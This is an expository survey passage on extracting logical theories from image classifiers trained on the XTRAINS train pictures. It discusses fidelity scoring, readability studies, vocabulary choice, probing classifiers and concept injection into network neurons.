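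This can happen when the concept values and the classification are trained together, because the classes then shape the concepts. Mapping networks are less prone to it, since they learn from concept labels only. But their inputs are activations of the main network, which was trained to separate the classes, so their outputs may still carry information about its classification. An imitation network that receives the raw outputs could match the main network very closely by using this information instead of the concepts. Fidelity should therefore be measured on the formula itself, applied to yes-or-no concept values, rather than on the imitation network.

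### Compared with a separate logic learner

The strongest argument for this approach is that it saves search time, because gradient descent adjusts all the weights at once and never has to list candidate formulas. In Barbiero and colleagues' experiments, training and translation together took between 23 seconds and three minutes. Bayesian Rule Lists, which first collects candidate rules and then selects among them, took about three days on the bird data. However, decision trees took at most eight seconds, and Barbiero and colleagues didn't time a learner such as DL-Learner or FastLAS.

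With only 11 concepts, the second network may not be needed. One can build a truth table of at most 2,048 rows directly from the main network's classifications, giving each row the most frequent one. No theory over the same yes-or-no concepts can have higher fidelity on the pictures used to build the table, so the table's fidelity is a useful benchmark for other theories. The entropy layer becomes valuable with a hundred concepts, when most rows would occur once or never and the main difficulty is deciding which concepts to keep.

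A truth table can represent every combination of its concepts with "and", "or" and "not". This includes "exactly one of two", which can be hard for DL-Learner's search to find. Barbiero and colleagues call their formulas first-order logic because each begins with "for every x". But the formulas, like the train theories of 2022, don't relate a train to its individual wagons.

Separate learners can also do well on some kinds of rule when the concepts are imperfect. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026) tested several methods on concept values from an image model trained with labels for only 15% of its data. Popper, a logic learner, scored an F1 of 1.0 on rules of the forms "there is an X", "X and Y" and "X or Y", but failed on other kinds. A decision tree was best at counting, with an F1 of only 0.57, and two probabilistic and neural methods reached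 about 0.75 on rules about all the objects in a picture.

The guarantees are weaker when a network learns the formula. The full truth table reproduces the network's thresholded outputs wherever identical rows have identical outputs, but nothing ensures that training has found the best few concepts or that the formula is the shortest. ILASP and FastLAS guarantee the lowest total of length and errors among the rules they allow. For a long list of concepts, it would be sensible to narrow the list to about ten with an entropy layer, then give those concepts and the main network's classifications to ILASP or FastLAS. The guarantee would then cover the formula but not the choice of concepts.

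## Measuring fidelity and readability and trading one for the other

ILASP and FastLAS find the theory with the lowest total of length and errors, but a user has to decide how much extra length to accept to avoid one error. To make that choice, the user needs a fidelity score they can interpret correctly and some idea of how much harder a longer theory is to read.

### The two scores of 2022

Ferreira and colleagues scored every theory in two ways. For a test picture X, let N(X) be the main network's classification and Y(X) the correct one. Let m(X) be the concept values that the mapping networks predict, c(X) the concept labels from the dataset, and H the theory. The definitions that Fulde gives then come to

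F_Main = share of test pictures with H(m(X)) = N(X)

F_XTrains = share of test pictures with H(c(X)) = Y(X)

F_Main is fidelity in the usual sense. F_XTrains measures whether the theory would correctly define the train type given the correct concept values, and it involves no neural network.

The scores differ both in where the concept values come from and in what the theory has to match, so a gap between them can have several causes:

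- If F_XTrains is much higher, the definition is right for the task, but either the mapping networks misread the concepts or the main network doesn't follow the definition.
- If F_Main is much higher, the network may follow a rule of its own, which is what a person looking for faults hopes to find. But information about the class may also have leaked into the mapping networks' outputs, and a defective definition then works better than it should.

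A third score helps to separate these cases. It is the share of pictures with H(c(X)) = N(X), meaning that the theory applied to the concept labels gives the same result as the main network. If this score is high and F_Main is low, errors in the mapping networks are lowering F_Main. If the reverse is true, the theory depends on something in the mapping networks' outputs besides the concepts.

In the main 2022 experiment, the two published scores differed by at most 1.1 points, and a network that misclassifies 1% of pictures could produce most of that gap. Leite and colleagues report that with the random sets of five concepts, F_XTrains averaged 71.9%, about as low as F_Main. Those theories were therefore poor definitions even with perfect concept values.

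Fidelity also does not determine the theory's accuracy, which is how often H(m(X)) matches Y(X). Suppose the network is wrong on 1% of pictures and the theory differs from the network on 1%. The theory is never wrong if these are the same pictures, and is wrong on 2% if the two sets do not overlap.

A simplified model can lose fidelity to the original without losing predictive performance. *How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) starts with a classifier that multiplies a customer's features together, each raised to a fitted power, and simplifies it in steps. One simplified version keeps only the direction of each feature's effect. On 30,000 credit records, it identified defaulters as well as a version with all the details (0.381 against 0.380 on a precision–recall measure for which guessing gives 0.221). But the two models' rankings of customers had a Kendall correlation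 of only 0.744, which means that, ignoring ties, they put about one pair of customers in eight in opposite orders. A lender could use the simpler model to predict defaults equally well, but it would be a poor guide to why the original model ranked one customer above another.

### How a high fidelity score can mislead

If a network accepts only 5% of inputs, the theory "never" has a fidelity of 95%. The overall score can also favour the wrong theory when neither is that trivial. The following invented theories describe a network that accepts 50 of 1,000 inputs:

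| Theory | Agrees on accepted inputs | Agrees on rejected inputs | Fidelity | Average of the two class scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Never" | 0 of 50 | 950 of 950 | 95% | 50% |
| Cautious | 25 of 50 | 945 of 950 | 97% | 74.7% |
| Generous | 40 of 50 | 920 of 950 | 96% | 88.4% |

The cautious theory has the highest fidelity but misses half of what the network accepts. The generous theory is more useful for finding out what the network accepts. It is therefore better to calculate a separate score for each class. The train experiments avoided the problem by testing on about as many accepted pictures as rejected ones, but the overall score from a balanced test doesn't apply when one class is rare.

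Chance affects every score too. For a fidelity f measured on n inputs, the usual 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(f(1 − f) ÷ n)

With 1,000 test pictures, a score of 99% has a margin of about 0.6 points either way. The generous theory's 80% on accepted inputs is based on only 50 cases, so its margin is 11 points. Larger tests are easy to run because the pictures need no labels. About 38,000 pictures would reduce the margin at 99% to 0.1 points.

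Fidelity varied between runs of the main 2022 experiment by 0.18 to 0.32 points, depending on the train type. By the same arithmetic, the random choice of 1,000 test pictures would alone produce standard deviations of about 0.17 to 0.36 points. If the published spreads are also standard deviations, the theories from different runs may have been equally faithful.

Another problem is that a theory can have high fidelity just by classifying inputs correctly. The correct labels agree with a 99% accurate network on 99% of inputs, but they contain no information about its errors. The network's accuracy is therefore a natural baseline for fidelity. In 2022 the Type A theory beat this baseline, but the Type B theory did not, as far as one can tell from the rounded accuracies.

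The most useful extra score for finding faults is fidelity on the inputs that the network misclassifies. With two classes, a theory that agrees with the network on these inputs makes the same mistakes, whereas a correct definition of the class would not. This score requires correct class labels and a large test set. A 99% accurate network misclassifies only about ten of 1,000 pictures, so finding 200 mistakes would take about 20,000 labelled pictures.

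All these scores also depend on the kind of input tested. Suppose a network responds to a train's total length, while the theory uses "has at least three wagons". The two mostly occur together in XTRAINS, so fidelity would be high. But a train with two very long wagons would meet the network's criterion and not the theory's. The mapping networks might also fail on a picture of such a train, since none of their training examples resembled it. A user who expects unfamiliar inputs should build test sets that differ from the training data in known ways, such as longer trains or different backgrounds, and report fidelity on each set separately.

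### Counting what a reader has to read

Most research uses size as a proxy for readability. *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (2021) lists the common measures for rule sets: the number of rules, the number of different attributes in them, the length of the longest rule, the overlap between rules, and the number of values a condition can take. For logical formulas, the nesting depth of brackets or exceptions is also worth measuring.

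Here are these counts for some definitions of train types. P stands for "has a passenger car", F for "has a freight wagon" and R for "has a reinforced car". Length is Lehmann and Hitzler's count, with each listed concept counted as one name.

| Definition | Conditions | Different concepts | Levels of brackets | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WarTrain ⊔ EmptyTrain | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| (FreightTrain ⊓ LongTrain) ⊔ (PassengerTrain ⊓ ¬EmptyTrain) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
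| (P ⊔ ¬F) ⊓ (R ⊔ ¬P) | 4 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| (P ⊓ R) ⊔ (¬P ⊓ ¬F) | 4 | 3 | 1 | 9 |

The last two rows are logically equivalent and have the same counts, but the last is easier to read. It translates directly to "a passenger car and a reinforced car, or neither a passenger car nor a freight wagon". The row above it is the definition as the logic learner wrote it in one of the 2022 experiments, and most people would have to work out its meaning on paper. It is therefore worth having a program rewrite a theory as a list of alternatives before anyone reads it.

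Some theories become much longer when rewritten that way. One of Lumadjeng and colleagues' simplified models predicts that a loan will default if at least six of seven conditions (such as "last payment low") hold. Written as alternatives, this takes seven rules with six conditions each. The total comes to 42 conditions because the notation has no symbol for "at least six of", although people have no trouble understanding the English sentence.

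Counting symbols is still useful for identifying theories that are too large to read, such as some neuron-based rule sets with hundreds of conditions. For theories of moderate size, it is more direct to measure how well people can use them. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) define one model as more *comprehensible* than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. They distinguish this from *plausibility*, which is roughly how likely a person is to accept the model as an explanation. A model that gives the same answer for every input is perfectly comprehensible, but few people would accept it as an explanation.

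### How people use rules

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, recruited 600 people online and gave them rules about the tastes or medical treatment of invented aliens, so that prior knowledge couldn't help. A typical rule said that the alien is sad if it is a weekend and raining, and another said what a sad alien wants to eat. Participants checked whether a recommendation followed from the rules. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), a follow-up with 900 people, also asked participants to make recommendations themselves and to judge whether changing an input would alter the answer.

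Both studies estimated how many seconds each kind of complexity added to a correct answer. The ranges cover the food and medicine versions:

| Change to the rules | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.3 to 3.8 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| One more term in each conclusion | 1.3 to 1.7 | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| One more intermediate concept, such as "sad" | 4.6 to 8.4 | 5.9 to 6.0 |
| Defining intermediate concepts on separate lines, instead of writing out their conditions where needed | 11.8 to 15.3 | 7.9 to 13.0 |
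| Repeating each input condition in one more line | 2.1 to 2.4 | 0.9 to 1.9 |

Some of the smaller effects could be due to chance, and the time added by each line differed threefold between the studies, so these numbers don't give a fixed time per line. The order of the effects is more informative. A new idea added more time than a new line, and repetition added little. Most measures of formula length don't reflect this difference, because they count a repeated concept as much as a new one.

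Participants were faster when the rules spelled out a concept's conditions each time than when the rules defined the concept once and then used its name. Both groups of researchers had expected the opposite. Looking up a definition on another line may take longer than reading a longer line.

The extra complexity had little effect on how often people were right. However, the researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed and excluded those who failed the practice questions. Only 367 of the 900 recruits remained in the 2019 analysis. In an office where people are too rushed to take the extra seconds, the added complexity might well lead to more errors.

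In the most relevant recent experiment, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (*Rules or Weights?*, 2026) trained neural networks to classify mushrooms and wines from six attributes, then described each network with a decision tree and, separately, with a weighted sum. They asked 340 people to predict the networks' classifications. The tree agreed with the network on exactly 90% of the cases shown, so a person who applied it perfectly would have scored 90%.

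With the tree in view, participants scored 78.7% on mushrooms and 74.8% on wines. If their mistakes were independent of the tree's errors, they misapplied it in about 14% of the mushroom cases and 19% of the wine cases. Their mistakes therefore lowered scores at least as much as the tree's imperfect fidelity did. When the tree was out of view, scores fell to 63.9% on both datasets, compared with 50% for guessing. Another 300 people failed a comprehension screening and did not take part, so the general public would probably do worse.

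Increasing the tree's depth from two levels to three made no significant difference. For trees this small, it seems reasonable to accept an extra condition for better fidelity, although the experiment doesn't show at what depth this stops being true.

Whether rules were the better format depended on the data and the task. On mushrooms, with the explanation in view, people did better with the tree than with the weighted sum (78.7% against 65.6%). On wines, people who had learned the weights remembered their explanation better than those who had learned the tree, scoring 72.3% with it out of view. They were also better at changing one attribute of a wine to alter the network's classification (43.6% against 26.8%).

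Studies comparing formats for presenting rules also conflict. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) describes a study in which people found specific conditions more easily in structured if-then text than in trees or tables. Narayanan and colleagues cite a 2011 credit-scoring study in which users preferred tables and were more accurate with them. They also cite a 2016 finding that people were faster and more accurate with rules that stand alone than with ordered lists, where each rule applies only if all the earlier ones fail. This finding counts against the FOLD family's ordered lists, at least for readers who want to look up a single case.

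Liking a rule is different from being able to use it. Fürnkranz and colleagues collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people on rules from four domains. They found no evidence that people preferred shorter rules, and in two domains people preferred longer ones. Extra conditions can make a rule more convincing without making it more faithful, so a user's approval is not a good reason to choose the longer of two theories.

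Preferences also vary with professional background. Lumadjeng and colleagues showed simplified loan and fraud models to 34 people in finance or AI research. The finance professionals chose a plain sentence of the form "predict default when these are high and those are low" in 57% of cases, while the AI researchers chose point systems and tallies in 72%. The finance group had only 14 people, so these percentages are rough. But a developer who chooses a format by asking colleagues could easily get one that doesn't suit the eventual readers.

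*EUCA* (2021), a design framework based on interviews with end users, notes that rules quickly become less appealing to lay readers as they get longer, and recommends highlighting the parts of a theory that apply to the case at hand. Some participants also mistook the rules for instructions that people had given the AI. Anyone presenting an induced theory should therefore explain that it was made afterwards to describe the network's classifications.

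### Putting a price on length

The simplest way to trade fidelity against length is to subtract a penalty λ for every symbol:

score = fidelity − λ × length

Suppose a logic learner offers three theories of the same network, of length 1, 3 and 9.

| Theory | Fidelity | Score at λ = 0.001 | Score at λ = 0.01 | Score at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length 1 | 80% | 0.799 | 0.790 | **0.700** |
| Length 3 | 97% | 0.967 | **0.940** | 0.670 |
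| Length 9 | 98.5% | **0.976** | 0.895 | 0.085 |

The choice changes where two scores are equal. For lengths 1 and 3,

0.80 − λ = 0.97 − 3λ, so λ = 0.17 ÷ 2 = 0.085

and for lengths 3 and 9,

0.97 − 3λ = 0.985 − 9λ, so λ = 0.015 ÷ 6 = 0.0025

The shortest theory scores best if λ is above 0.085, the longest if it is below 0.0025, and the middle one in between. These thresholds are the fidelity gained per extra symbol, which is 8.5 points for each of the first two symbols and a quarter of a point for each of the next six. Because the upper threshold is 34 times the lower one, a user with only a vague idea of the right value of λ would still choose the middle theory.

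FastLAS makes the same trade but penalises errors instead of length. With N examples and a penalty p for each error, its total ranks theories in the same order as a length penalty of λ = 1 ÷ (pN). For 1,000 examples, the lower switching point of 0.0025 corresponds to p = 0.4. A value of p that suits 1,000 examples will therefore favour much longer theories with 100,000, unless the user lowers p in proportion.

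A linear penalty can also overlook a useful theory. A fourth theory, of length 5 with 97.2% fidelity, would never have the best score, because at every λ either the theory of length 3 or the one of length 9 scores higher. But it would suit readers who can cope with at most five symbols. It is safer to have the learner report the most faithful theory at each length, and then look at the whole list.

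People may find it easier to choose a tolerance, meaning how large a loss they will accept, than a penalty on length. Lumadjeng and colleagues used a tolerance to shorten their formulas, keeping the fewest features that held validation performance within 0.01 of the full model's. On one loan dataset, this reduced 42 features to about seven with almost no loss in performance. For the three theories above, a tolerance of two points below the best fidelity selects the theory of length 3, and a tolerance of one point selects the theory of length 9.

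The right tolerance depends on who will use the theory. If people will apply it by hand, their own mistakes count too. When a theory has fidelity f and readers misapply it in a share r of cases, independently of its errors, their answers match the network's in

f(1 − r) + (1 − f)r

of cases. If readers slip 3% of the time with the theory of length 3 and 10% of the time with the theory of length 9, they match the network in 94.2% and 88.8% of cases. The less faithful theory is then the better guide in practice. A program that applies the theory makes no slips, so the length matters much less there.

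A person auditing the network has a different reason to look at the longer theory. The 1.5 points between lengths 3 and 9 are 15 pictures in 1,000, and it matters which ones. If they are scattered, they are probably misread concepts and don't justify six more symbols. If they are all trains of one rare kind, the extra conditions may describe a real pattern in the network's classifications. The auditor should also check that the gain isn't chance. On 1,000 test pictures, the two theories mispredict the network's output 30 and 15 times, and if none of these errors overlap, the 1.5-point difference has a margin of error of about 1.3 points. The fidelity of the better-scoring theory should then be measured again on new pictures, because the best score in a comparison tends to be partly luck.

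### Whole trains or single wagons

All of this takes the list of concepts as given. Ferreira and colleagues also tested what happens when the list changes, using the same three networks and two different vocabularies. One had six concepts about whole trains, such as "war train" and "long freight train". The other had ten concepts about wagons, such as "has a reinforced car", "has at least two freight wagons" and "has a long passenger car". They repeated each experiment 20 times. Leite and colleagues show the resulting definitions and scores:

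| Type | Vocabulary | Induced definition | Length | F_Main | F_XTrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | trains | war train or empty train | 3 | 99.76% ± 0.19 | 100% |
| A | wagons | (passenger car or no freight wagon) and (reinforced car or no passenger car) | 9 | 94.55% ± 10.14 | 94.44% ± 11.12 |
| B | trains | long freight train or passenger train | 3 | 98.82% ± 0.39 | 100% |
| B | wagons | long passenger car, or at least three wagons with at least two freight wagons | 5 | 97.50% ± 0.52 | 96.73% ± 1.18 |
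| C | trains | mixed train or rural train | 3 | 99.46% ± 0.20 | 100% |
| C | wagons | empty wagon, and either no long wagon or at least three wagons with a passenger car | 8 | 98.16% ± 0.36 | 99.02% ± 0.56 |

The wagon-level theories are longer and less faithful in every case, so the usual exchange of length for fidelity doesn't explain the difference. With the whole-train list, three symbols are enough for a correct definition of Type B. The wagon-level list can also express a correct definition, but it takes nine:

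long passenger car ⊔ at least two passenger cars ⊔ (at least two freight wagons ⊓ (at least two long wagons ⊔ at least three wagons))

The learner's definition has only five, and it misses both trains with just two short passenger cars and trains with just two long freight wagons. As with the random sets of concepts, the cause may be the learner's bias towards short theories or the accuracy threshold for mapping networks. Either way, the change of vocabulary made a correct definition three times as long, and no choice of λ can shorten it.

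The vocabulary also affects fidelity through the mapping networks. Misread concepts reduce the fidelity of longer theories more, and some wagon-level concepts are hard to read, such as "has a long wagon" in the Type B network. Misreading may also be why the gap is reversed for Type B, where F_Main is slightly higher than F_XTrains. The mapping network for "has a long passenger car" may have responded to some trains with two short passenger cars, because the main network treats both as passenger trains. The theory would then match the main network on those trains only because the concept was misread.

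The Type A result has a different explanation. The wagon-level definition, which is the formula from the table of readability counts, looks unlike the ontology's definition, and Fulde reports that it is neither a subclass nor a superclass of it. That is right as formal logic, partly because a locomotive without wagons satisfies only the induced definition. But every XTRAINS train has at least one wagon, and each wagon is a passenger car, a freight wagon or empty. On these trains, the induced definition therefore means "war train or empty train" and is always correct.

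The large spread suggests that the average is only 94.44% because a few runs went badly wrong. If 16 of the 20 runs had found a perfect definition and the other four had found one that scored about 72%, the mean would be 94.44% and the standard deviation 11.12, exactly as published. Other patterns could give the same figures, but the typical run was almost certainly much better than the average. Repeating the induction several times and comparing the results is therefore worthwhile, because a single run might be one of the bad ones.

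A short theory about whole trains, such as "war train or empty train", is easy to read only for someone who knows that a war train has a reinforced car and a passenger car. Anyone else also has to read the definition, and the experiments with aliens suggest that looking up such definitions is slow. Those participants were new to every concept, though, and a railway expert who has used the term for years wouldn't need to look it up. The whole-train vocabulary also relies on people who can label war trains reliably, while almost anyone can label a wagon as reinforced after seeing two examples.

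The best vocabulary therefore depends on which words the readers already know. If both kinds of concept are available, a user can induce a theory from each list and give readers the one that uses words they know. If that theory has clearly lower fidelity, the user can also give the learner both lists and let it use a whole-train concept only where the wagon-level ones need too many symbols.

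## Testing whether the theory describes what the network uses

A theory can agree with a network on every test picture and still be wrong about how the network classifies them. Suppose that in some collection of pictures, every long train has a reinforced car and no short train does. "Long trains" and "trains with a reinforced car" then pick out the same pictures. If a network accepts trains because of their reinforced cars, both definitions have a fidelity of 100%, but only the second describes what the network uses. Distinguishing them requires a picture unlike those in the collection, such as one of a short train with a reinforced car, which the network would accept and the first definition would exclude.

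Mapping networks can introduce a similar error by detecting a concept from information that is present in the main network's activations but has no effect on its output. If the concept correlates with the output class, the logic learner may still include it in the theory.

Whether this counts as a defect depends on what a theory is for. In *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues draw on the philosopher Bas van Fraassen to ask what a scientific theory of a black-box model would be. Van Fraassen holds that science aims at theories that are right about everything observable, and that accepting a theory doesn't require believing in the unobservable things it mentions. If researchers could observe only a network's outputs, the two definitions above would be equally good. But they can also record and change its activations, so they can hold a theory to a higher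 standard.

### Readable but unused

The clearest evidence that networks record information they don't need comes from research on language. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some networks on an ordinary sample of sentence pairs and others on an equally large set in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. They then trained probes to read the tense of new sentences from each network, and did the same for two other properties. The table gives the probes' accuracy for one of the network designs, where guessing would score 50%.

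| Property | Pretrained word vectors, property varied | Pretrained word vectors, property constant | Word vectors learned from scratch, property varied | Word vectors learned from scratch, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Subject singular or plural | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Object singular or plural | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

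The probes did about equally well whether or not the task could have used the property. Much of the information came from the word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words), which had been trained beforehand on another task. This matters for theory induction because many image classifiers also start from a pretrained model, and their activations may contain concepts left over from pretraining.

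Training from scratch reduces the problem but does not remove it. In an artificial test, Ravichander and colleagues had networks decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. The "c" had no bearing on the task, but probes detected it well above chance. They detected it less well in smaller networks, probably because those had less room for irrelevant information. The networks that classify trains seem to have retained less irrelevant information, since no mapping network could extract "has an open-roof car" from them.

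One can test whether a network uses a property by removing the property from its activations and checking whether its predictions change. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the direction the probe used from the activations, and repeated this until a new probe did no better than always giving the most common answer. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word, which it had done 94% of the time before any removal. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

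| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
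| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could read the start and end of phrases quite well, but removing this information did not harm BERT's predictions. An earlier layer may already have used it. Removing parts of speech, by contrast, did far more damage than removing random directions. The result for grammatical relations is much weaker evidence of use, because removing them meant deleting 738 of the layer's 768 directions, and deleting 738 at random did almost as much damage.

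A probe can also rely on a feature that is only correlated with the concept, even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy, as Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. An invented example shows why. One activation, r, measures how reinforced a train's walls are, another, l, measures the train's length, and the concept is "has a reinforced car".

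| Picture | r | l | Reinforced car? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | yes |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | no |
| 4 | −3 | 1 | no |

The rules "r is positive" and "r + l is positive" both classify all four pictures correctly. The closest pictures lie at a distance of 1 from the first rule's boundary, while every picture lies at a distance of 1.41 from the second's. With separable examples, standard training moves towards the boundary farthest from the closest examples, so the probe ends up giving length as much weight as reinforcement. This happens because length matches the label by chance in the two borderline pictures, 1 and 3. The probe would then miss a short train with r = 0.5 and l = −1.

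This makes a fall in accuracy weaker evidence, under Elazar and colleagues' method, that the network used a concept. Removing what such a probe detects also removes information about length, so accuracy may fall even if the network never used reinforcement. This problem affects the finding about phrase boundaries less, because accuracy didn't fall in that case.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a 2018 experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a language model's activations. The model then did better on sentences that test whether verbs agree with their subjects, so this probe did find something the model used. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, and confirming those hypotheses by other means, such as interventions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise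 warns that later layers may never use a property that a probe can read. An induced theory depends on several probes at once, so it needs at least as much caution.

### The traffic-signal experiment

In one of their 2022 experiments, Ferreira and colleagues tested whether the mapping networks make the theories more specific to the main network. They added four traffic signals to the train pictures, at the top left, top right, bottom left and bottom right. A signal is on if it contains any symbol. The main network had to recognise the class On, which contains every picture with at least one signal on.

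The dataset had a built-in redundancy. Whenever a top signal was on, at least one bottom signal was on too, and vice versa. A network could therefore do the task perfectly by using only the top pair or only the bottom pair:

On ≡ TopLeftOn ⊔ TopRightOn
On ≡ BottomLeftOn ⊔ BottomRightOn

Ferreira and colleagues trained 50 main networks, each at least 90% accurate, and induced theories for them in two ways. When the concept values came from the dataset's labels, the learner always returned the bottom pair. Both definitions fit the labels perfectly and have the same length, so the choice presumably came from a fixed feature of the search, such as the order in which the learner tries concepts.

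When the concept values came from mapping networks, the theories varied:

| Induced theory | Share of the 50 networks | Number of networks |
|---|---|---|
| Top pair | 22% | 11 |
| Bottom pair | 42% | 21 |
| Other combinations | 36% | 18 |

The likely mechanism is that the mapping networks can detect some signals more accurately than others. Suppose a main network responds only to the top pair. A mapping network for "bottom left on" could still infer from the top signals that some bottom signal is on, but not which one, so it would often be wrong. If the top concepts are right 99% of the time and the bottom ones 92%, with independent errors, the top definition correctly rejects a picture with no signal on in 98% of cases and the bottom definition in 85%, so the learner would prefer the top pair.

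The experiment supports the limited conclusion that theories learned through mapping networks can reflect differences between networks, which theories learned from labels could not do even if the networks solved the task differently. The 11 top-pair theories are the best evidence, because the learner never chose that pair by default. Some of the 21 bottom-pair theories may be the result of ties, in which both pairs were equally readable and the search returned the bottom pair by default.

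Fulde goes further and concludes that 22% of the networks learned to classify pictures from the top signals alone. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it shows only which signals the mapping networks could read best, and the main network may not use those signals. Some results may also be due to chance in training the mapping networks. Retraining them several times for the same main network would show whether its theory stays the same.

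The 18 other theories are harder to interpret. A definition that joins all four signals with "or" would be correct for this dataset, and a network might well use all four. A definition with one top signal and one bottom signal would be wrong for some pictures, but a network only had to be 90% accurate, so the definition might describe a mistake the network really makes.

A more direct test would be to draw pictures that break the dataset's rule, with only a top signal on or only a bottom signal on. A network that uses just the top pair should accept the pictures with a top signal on and reject those with a bottom signal on. Neither Fulde nor Leite and colleagues report this test.

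Ferreira and colleagues describe the theories in the 2022 paper's abstract as faithful to the representations the networks learned. The evidence supports this description better than a claim about how the networks decide. Two of the four researchers, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, were more cautious later in *On Modifying the Perception of a Neural Network* (2025). They write that such a theory "mostly captures correlations" between the concepts and the output because it comes from observations, and they therefore consider it unsuitable for predicting what would happen if a concept changed.

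### Concept injection

Their own method makes such changes directly. It sets a few neurons to the values they usually take when a concept is present or absent, and leaves the rest of the network as it is. They call this injecting a concept:

1. Collect 200 pictures that show the concept and 200 that don't, and record every neuron's activation for each.
2. Score each neuron by how well its activations separate the two groups.
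3. Select the neurons that score above a threshold. To set the threshold, start high and lower it step by step, testing the effect of the injection on 80 of the pictures. Stop when 15 more neurons have brought no improvement.
4. For each selected neuron, calculate its median activation with the concept and its median without.
5. Run a new picture through the network, replace the selected neurons' activations with one of the two medians, and read the output.

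The score that worked best measures the overlap between two curves. Let f₊ be the estimated distribution of a neuron's activations for pictures with the concept, and f₋ the distribution for pictures without it. Then

score = 1 − ∫ min(f₊(x), f₋(x)) dx

The score is 1 if the curves don't overlap and 0 if they are identical.

Suppose a neuron's median activation is 2.4 for trains with a reinforced car and −0.3 for other trains. For a picture without a reinforced car, the neuron outputs −0.5. Injecting "has a reinforced car" replaces −0.5 with 2.4, and the later layers calculate their activations from the new value as usual.

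A mapping network needs only enough neurons to identify the concept, but injection should change every neuron sensitive to it. Any neurons left unchanged still carry the old information.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tested the method on the Type A network, which has about two million neurons. They injected the presence or absence of four relevant concepts, and used the dataset's ontology to work out whether the output should change. For example, a train with a passenger car and no reinforced car is not a war train, so adding "has a reinforced car" should make the network classify it as Type A. They changed an average of only 16 neurons, and the output was as expected for 98.0% of the test pictures.

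| Concept | Neurons changed | Adding it should leave the output alone | Adding it should change the output | Removing it should leave the output alone | Removing it should change the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty train | 14 | 100.0% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| War train | 11 | 100.0% | 97.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Has a reinforced car | 18 | 99.0% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 92.0% |
| Has a passenger car | 21 | 98.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% | 91.0% |

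The first two rows are less impressive than they look. A train is type A if it is a war train or an empty train, so the neurons for these concepts are probably very close to the output, and changing them is almost the same as setting the output directly.

The row for reinforced cars is much better evidence. A reinforced car makes a train Type A only if the train also has a passenger car, so the same 18 neurons had to change the output for some pictures and not for others. They did both in at least 99% of cases. Neurons that simply pushed the network towards "Type A" could not have done this. The network must combine the injected information with information from its other neurons about the rest of the train.

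Most concepts that are not relevant to Type A had no suitable neurons. Averaged over the 20 best neurons, the separation score was 0.22 for "has a long wagon" and 0.23 for "has an open-roof car", compared with 0.87 to 0.96 for the four relevant concepts. "Mixed train" had an intermediate score of 0.67, and its best neurons individually identified mixed trains with an average accuracy of 84%. The correlation problem also arises here for single neurons. Every mixed train has a passenger car, so these neurons may simply respond to passenger cars.

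The method needs few labeled pictures. With about 60 per concept, more than 90% of outputs were as expected, and the results stopped improving at around 300.

#### Where the expectations come from

The 98.0% figure measures agreement with the dataset's ontology. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite did not test any induced theory. They also used the ontology's expected outputs to choose how many neurons to change, which could favour neurons that make the network appear to follow the ontology. This effect is probably small, because the tuning only determines how far down a ranked list to go and the test pictures were separate.

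The exceptions suggest where the network departs from the ontology. "Has a passenger car" gave the worst results, and de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite traced the failures to its relation with "empty train". When they injected "has a passenger car" into 1,000 pictures of empty trains, a mapping network for "empty train" stopped detecting an empty train in only 2% of them. When they instead injected "empty train" into 1,000 pictures of trains with passenger cars, the mapping network for passenger cars changed its answer in 95.6%.

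They conclude that the network has learned that empty trains have no passenger cars, but not that a train with a passenger car isn't empty. The two statements are logically equivalent, so a description of the network in ordinary logic can't express this difference. The 95.6% also has a simpler explanation. If the mapping network for passenger cars takes the altered neurons among its inputs, it may have learned to associate "empty train" activity with having no passenger cars. Its output would then change even if nothing else in the main network did.

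*On Modifying a Neural Network's Perception* (2023), an earlier version of the work, reports a more serious failure. When de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite removed "has a passenger car" from Type A trains that should have remained Type A, the network gave the expected output for only 74.5% of them. They suspected that it had learned a spurious correlation. The 2025 version groups the test pictures differently, so its figures don't show whether this weakness remains.

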